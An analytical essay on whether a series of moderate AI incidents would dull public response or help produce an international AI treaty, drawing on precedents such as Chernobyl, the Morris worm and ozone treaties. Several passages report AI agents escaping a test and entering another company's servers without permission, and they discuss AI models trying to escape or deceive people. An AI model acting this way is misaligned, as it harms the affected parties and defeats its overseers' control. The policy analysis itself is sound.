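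Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that companies had routinely run tests like OpenAI's for years, but that models had become powerful enough for a failed test to affect real systems. If Saxe is right, AI companies do a great deal of routine work that can now cause incidents.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that early incidents would tend to be mild. Models try to escape or deceive people before they can do it well, so the first attempts are rare, clumsy and mostly confined to laboratories. The damage an AI caused would not be proportional to its capability, so one a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a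 tenth of the planet. They also think nobody could recover from a hostile superintelligence, so only much weaker systems could cause incidents that prompt an agreement.

Even if most AI incidents were moderate, the exceptions could be much worse. Most floods are moderate, but a country that has a terrible one every decade has different politics from a country that never does. An AI-assisted attack that cut off electricity for a week could create a peak of attention no matter how many small incidents had come before it.

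### Will each incident draw less response?

In 2026, writers who share the aims of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an immediate halt to progress in general AI, listed the conditions for an effective warning shot. People would have to notice it, blame AI for it, and turn against further development while there was still time to act. It would also have to be sudden, because people adjust to gradual change, which the writers call "frog boiling", and unexpected, because an event that everyone had predicted gives nobody a reason to reconsider.

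The writers give armed robots as an example. Drones dropped tear gas on people in 2018 and 2024, which caused outrage in the region but no lasting response. In April 2026 Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines, but it was mainly defence news. They think it quite plausible that no warning shot will ever bring an adequate response to superintelligence.

*The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (Elmore, 2025) describes how a much worse event could also be wasted as a warning. Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines an AI that runs intensive care equipment and kills several thousand patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have lost interest, and they worry less about the next case because they have heard something like it before. But much of the trouble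 in this story comes from confusion about the cause, which would arise even if there had been no earlier incidents.

The writer Gwern points out that "warning shot" describes a conclusion people draw from an event. By definition, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so anyone who already doubted the danger can call it a minor bug that engineers soon fixed. Dillon and Tinsley's experiments support this for near misses with no visible harm. These made people less careful, but near misses with obvious signs of harm did not.

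The July incident surprised officials even though it followed several others, because it was a new kind of incident. Moore and colleagues found that people judge temperature against a baseline that moves with experience. This suggests that a fast-changing technology might keep surprising people, because faster change widens the gap between events and what seems normal. If incidents grew worse by one step a year and people compared them with experience four years old on average, each would seem four steps worse than normal. At a tenth of that rate, the gap would be 0.4 steps. People may adjust to AI news in months instead of years, which would also shrink the gap.

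The second premise is therefore most plausible for a run of similar incidents, such as a series of small data thefts, and much less plausible if the incidents keep getting worse or changing in type.

### Crying wolf

Repeated warnings can lose their force, just as repeated incidents can. If experts predict catastrophe every time an AI escapes from a test and none follows, the public might ignore the next prediction, even if people still react to actual harm.

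PreventionWeb describes a University of Washington experiment in which false alarms made people less likely to follow advice based on weather forecasts. Participants had to decide whether to salt roads that might freeze. They followed the advice more often when the forecast also gave the probability of freezing. But in real evacuations, Dow and Cutter found no sign that an earlier false alarm kept people at home.

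The fear of raising a false alarm may do more harm than false alarms do. In ten studies with 5,342 participants, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (*Crying wolf*, 2024) found that people were reluctant to warn about unlikely but large-scale risks. They expected others to call them alarmist and blame them for wasted resources if nothing happened. If a few predictions made after moderate AI incidents were widely mocked, experts could therefore stop giving warnings while the public was still listening.

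*The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* recommends asking what probability a warning gave for the disaster, and whether that was high enough to justify precautions. If the chance of a disaster is 5 per cent a year, ten years will pass without one about 60 per cent of the time, so ten quiet years hardly refute the warning. This is difficult for campaigners because carefully hedged statements seldom create political urgency.

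### Alarm that turns into defence

An incident can frighten people and still lead them away from limits on AI. When Anthropic reported the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, it argued for continuing to release models that could be misused in this way because defenders need the same abilities.

The Hugging Face incident, in which a company lost control of its AI, similarly became an argument for making powerful AI more widely available. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face could not use the leading American models to defend itself, because the US government had required limits on their cybersecurity abilities. It used Chinese models instead. The following week Nvidia, which makes AI chips, launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open tools for defence. Platformer considers the alliance mostly a lobbying effort against limits on open models.

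Yudkowsky and Soares expect companies to argue the same way after a worse disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, the companies could say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes a more favourable view. It recommends that we expect and even welcome incidents like the one in July, because they show weaknesses before a malicious attacker does. The article compares the July incident with the Morris worm of 1988, a graduate student's program that spread to about 6,000 computers, roughly 10 per cent of the internet. The worm led to the first Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), which coordinates the response to attacks. CERT began with four part-time workers, and a worldwide network of such teams took until about 2005 to develop.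 The article warns against banning kinds of experiment when building the capacity to respond is more urgent.

This is absorption, and it would have the same mixed effect as cyber insurance. Better response teams would reduce the harm from moderate incidents, and so reduce demand for a treaty, but a very large incident might still overwhelm them. Absorption doesn't depend on people growing used to incidents, though. CERT formed after the first large worm, and Nvidia's alliance formed after the first incident of its kind, so neither is evidence that repetition had weakened anyone's response.

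### Does agreement depend on peaks of attention?

A peak in public attention clearly helped governments reach agreements on hijackings and tankers. But they reached the 2011 agreement on influenza viruses with almost no public attention, and they adopted the first ozone treaty in March 1985, two months before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. That treaty contained few obligations, though, and the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals responsible, came in 1987, after the discovery.

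Comparing these crises with the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and with COVID-19 suggests that a crisis tends to lead to an agreement when five conditions are already in place. The table applies these conditions to AI.

| Condition | Chernobyl, 1986 | AI, late 2026 | Could more moderate incidents help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted body that can bring governments together | The International Atomic Energy Agency, with the Soviet Union as a member | No equivalent | Yes, if governments use them to build one |
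| A clear cause | Fallout traceable to one reactor | Clear at Hugging Face once OpenAI confirmed it, but often disputed | Yes, if companies publish their records |
| Harm across borders | Fallout over much of Europe | Some, as in Mexico and Australia | Only if they affect several countries |
| Governments with reasons to agree | Shared alarm, and more openness in Moscow | American and Chinese rivalry, alongside talks | Probably not much |
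| A solution ready to adopt | Guidelines published in 1985 | A channel for reporting incidents, without agreed thresholds | Yes, by showing what a draft must cover |

None of the five is about how many similar events came before. Repetition could even help with some of them, as it did in nuclear safety. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 led to no treaty, but American power companies created a body in response to set standards and inspect one another's plants. After Chernobyl, nuclear operators around the world used that body as a model for their own.

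The 2011 accident at Fukushima received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan. This is weaker evidence of habituation than it first appears, because governments had less reason to write new conventions. The 1986 conventions already covered warnings and assistance, and most of the fallout landed in Japan or the Pacific.

The five conditions overlap and come from a few famous cases, so they are more useful as a checklist than as a forecast. The world already had an established health agency when COVID-19 began, yet countries still left the hardest part of the resulting treaty unfinished. The cases suggest that a peak of attention often helps but is seldom enough to produce an agreement. The third premise is too strong, though it may hold for a treaty that imposes heavy burdens on rival powers.

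Even a large incident may not create a single peak in public pressure. The essay *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* argues that political groups now get such different news that they may not hear the same warning. If so, a treaty would need either an event that is hard to explain away or support built up beforehand.

### Could anything else sustain the pressure?

The AI researcher David Scott Krueger thinks so. In *Warning Shots: A Theory*, Krueger argues that the number of people concerned about AI has grown over the past fifteen years, and especially quickly since the start of 2026. Job losses could also create support for limits without any accident. Many people who seem indifferent have not paid attention or understood the problem, so explaining it to them could build some of the support that a disaster would.

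Krueger has more recently argued that advocates compare AI with the wrong disasters. Politicians could usually wait for a flood or a tanker spill before acting, because it was unlikely to kill them. An AI that could kill everyone also threatens the people in power, and if they come to believe this, they should treat it as they would a possible war. Krueger compares it with nuclear weapons, whose destructive power governments understood before anyone had exploded one.

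The comparison also shows that fear doesn't guarantee agreement. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted nuclear disarmament but could not agree on how to do it. They signed their first treaty limiting nuclear tests in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to war. Leaders who fear for their lives may also fear a rival more than the technology, as several senators did at the September hearing.

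The argument applies to leaders who already think AI could kill them, and some people doubt that abstract reasoning will convince many others. Beliefs about danger often change after a vivid event, though it need not be a disaster, as Jacob Coxon's resignation showed. Elmore recalls that an ordinary conversation with ChatGPT was enough to make her change careers, because she already had views about what such a machine would mean.

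The fourth premise is the weakest. Job losses, electricity prices, insiders' warnings and organised campaigns could all keep AI on the agenda between incidents, so incidents are unlikely to be the only source of pressure. These other sources might not all produce support for the same agreement, since someone angry about a data centre may want a local planning rule.

Habituation is a good reason not to rely on a series of moderate AI incidents to produce a treaty, but a much weaker reason to expect that they would make a treaty less likely than if they had never happened. They would do that only if people also became indifferent to much worse or unfamiliar incidents, and the hijackings of 1972 are evidence against this.

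### Perhaps people should stay calm

So far the argument has treated a weaker response as a loss. It may instead be a sensible judgement about the danger.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, while people remain in control. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts disastrously against its developers' or users' intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could establish whether it is. An asteroid posed a risk of this kind in early 2025, when astronomers gave it a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth and then found, after more measurements, that it would miss.

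Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that organisations trust a system with important work only after it has done well at less important work. A robot that stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly would never get a more powerful job. On this view, engineers make a technology safe through mild failures, and we should want more of these to happen early. They favour resilience, which includes incident reporting, early warning and stronger defences. They oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because a flaw in one widely used model could then affect everyone.

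The Hugging Face incident counts against part of this argument. The agents gained access to another company's servers without permission during a test, before the newer model had any customers. Promoting a system gradually protects people only if the system stays within the access it has been given. A defender of the essay could reply that the damage was small, the company found out, and better isolation would prevent a repeat.

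Other critics think the alarm in July was misplaced. Bode, in *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, describes most stories about AI escaping as self-serving marketing. Bode notes that OpenAI had deliberately turned off some safeguards and cites an industry group's finding that the agents were clumsy and repeated work they had already done. Oli Buckley, a cybersecurity professor at Loughborough University, said the models had not decided to rebel but had pursued a goal further than their operators expected.

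Several of these critics still fault OpenAI. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident. The social scientist Hannes Cools said in WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* that talk of an AI acting on its own draws some criticism away from OpenAI. If careless engineering was the cause, there is a good case for enforceable safety standards, much like the equipment rules for tankers, so someone who rejects the phrase "rogue AI" can still want a treaty.

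*Digital Security Under Compound Threats* (2026) examined how North Korean defectors in China got used to the risk of surveillance. Some grew less afraid as they learned more about the threat and took more precise precautions, which the study calls "adaptive" habituation. Others relaxed only because time had passed and nothing bad had happened, which it calls "erosive". By that distinction, calm after the Hugging Face incident would be justified if companies had found and fixed the causes, but not merely because nobody had died.

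### Why mild incidents say little about later ones

The observer in the earlier Bayesian example grew less worried about the severity of each incident because she assumed that the mix of mild and catastrophic incidents never changed. Suppose instead that as AI systems become more capable, the share of incidents that are catastrophic doubles each year, starting at 0.1 per cent, and that there are 20 incidents a year.

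In the first five years there would be 100 incidents, and the chance that none was catastrophic would be about 54 per cent. In the sixth year the share of incidents that were catastrophic would reach 3.2 per cent, and the chance of at least one catastrophe that year would be 48 per cent. An observer who began with the same belief about severity as in the earlier example, and still assumed a constant share, would estimate that chance at about 16 per cent.

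She could not tell from the mild record which assumption was right. The chance of 100 mild incidents in a row would have been about 90 per cent if the share had stayed at 0.1 per cent, and 54 per cent if the share had been doubling. Someone who first thought the two equally likely would still give doubling a 37 per cent chance after all 100 incidents.

The doubling is hypothetical, and the share could also fall if defences improve faster than attacks. The calculation shows that counting mild incidents is a poor way to tell whether AI is becoming catastrophic, and that testing what models can do and whether safeguards hold against them would be much more informative. This also limits the comparison with aircraft or cars, where engineers can learn from many accidents involving much the same machine.

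### Counting incidents together

If people react less to each incident, a rule could be triggered by their combined harm instead. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that existing laws mostly apply to each incident separately. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, sets thresholds that a single incident must reach, such as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property losses above $1 billion. Ten incidents that each seriously injured six people would injure 60 in total, but none would reach the threshold.

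European rules, by contrast, require banks and other financial firms to add together related computer failures that have the same root cause. Gomez and colleagues built a similar step into an eight-part procedure for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, and tried it on ten cases. One was the use of the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of people without their consent, which peaked at about 6,700 images an hour. The images qualified for escalation only when judged as a group.

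This would make incidents add up automatically, because the tenth would count as much as the first even if it shocked nobody. But someone must decide which incidents share a cause. Agents that escaped from tests at three companies might reveal one common weakness or three separate mistakes. The severity scale was also a problem. The researchers acknowledged that the Grok case did not reach "severe" in any category under the scale's numerical descriptions, so escalating it seems to have depended on judgement.

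Some AI harms happen continuously, so they are hard to count as separate incidents. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. A rule that treated this as an emergency would set off a permanent alarm, which people would soon ignore. Gomez and colleagues instead propose tolerating a baseline level of harm and raising an alarm only when harm rises abnormally above it. Banks already monitor fraud this way.

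A tolerance could bring back the problem it is meant to solve. Suppose officials reset the baseline each year and act only if harm rises by more than 25 per cent. Harm that grew by 20 per cent a year would never prompt them to act, even though it would be more than six times as high after ten years. A baseline fixed at the start would avoid this. The rule would also need mandatory reporting, because AI companies hold most of the data and have the least reason to report it.

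### Deciding which harms have become endemic

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from disease control to sort types of AI incident into six phases: no known cases, rare, rapidly expanding, endemic without effective controls, endemic with controls, and rare with controls. "Endemic" means that the harm continues at a steady, high rate. Each phase would call for different measures, from early monitoring to compulsory reporting and audits.

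The method is meant to separate a real increase in risk from more use of AI or more news coverage. For self-driving cars, the researchers could divide incidents by the miles driven in California and compare media reports with the collision reports that companies must file. Even with this data, they could not reliably identify the phase from statistics alone. News-based records reached the database after an average delay of 170 days, and 57 per cent of months had no recorded incident. The researchers conclude that panels of experts should make the decision, guided by the data.

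Publicly declaring that a harm is expanding rapidly could turn many incidents, each too small to be a focusing event on its own, into one. Some advocates have proposed something similar for test results, with national AI safety institutes combining worrying findings into one prominent report every six months. Either might become less effective with repetition. A label can also make people resigned. Officials who hear that deepfake fraud is endemic may conclude that they have to live with it.

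Phases are also a poor guide to rare catastrophes. Escapes by AI agents have no obvious measure of exposure comparable to miles driven for cars, and a type of incident could stay in the "rare" phase while each case became far more dangerous. A panel would have to consider capability and severity as well as frequency.

### Drafting agreements in advance

The remedy with the best record is to have a draft agreement ready before a crisis. After Chernobyl and the tanker accidents of 1976–77, negotiators already had something to work from. For AI, a modest draft could turn the channel between the United States and China into a wider duty to warn. It would specify which incidents governments must report, within how many hours, to whom, and with what information. Governments could test the procedure on moderate incidents and use each one to improve the draft, even if the public ignored the incident.

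A more ambitious draft could set a threshold that triggers measures such as an emergency meeting or a temporary halt to certain tests. Governments would then need to focus on the issue once, when they accepted the rule, instead of after every incident. The threshold could be too narrow, as it was for the World Bank's pandemic bonds. A government could also deny that an incident had met it, especially if the evidence was on a company's private servers.

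Draft treaties can also go out of date. One written in 2023 might have focused on chatbots and missed agents that break into other companies' computers, so a permanent body would have to keep revising it. Supporters of other policies prepare for crises too. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that some American officials already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq before the attacks of September 2001, and used the attacks to help bring that about. After a serious AI incident, a treaty would have to compete with existing plans for faster military AI, tighter export controls or larger subsidies for domestic companies.

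Preparation also can't settle who gives up what, and that dispute is still holding up the Pandemic Agreement. An AI treaty limiting the most capable models would raise the same problem, since the United States and China would each want proof that the other was complying.
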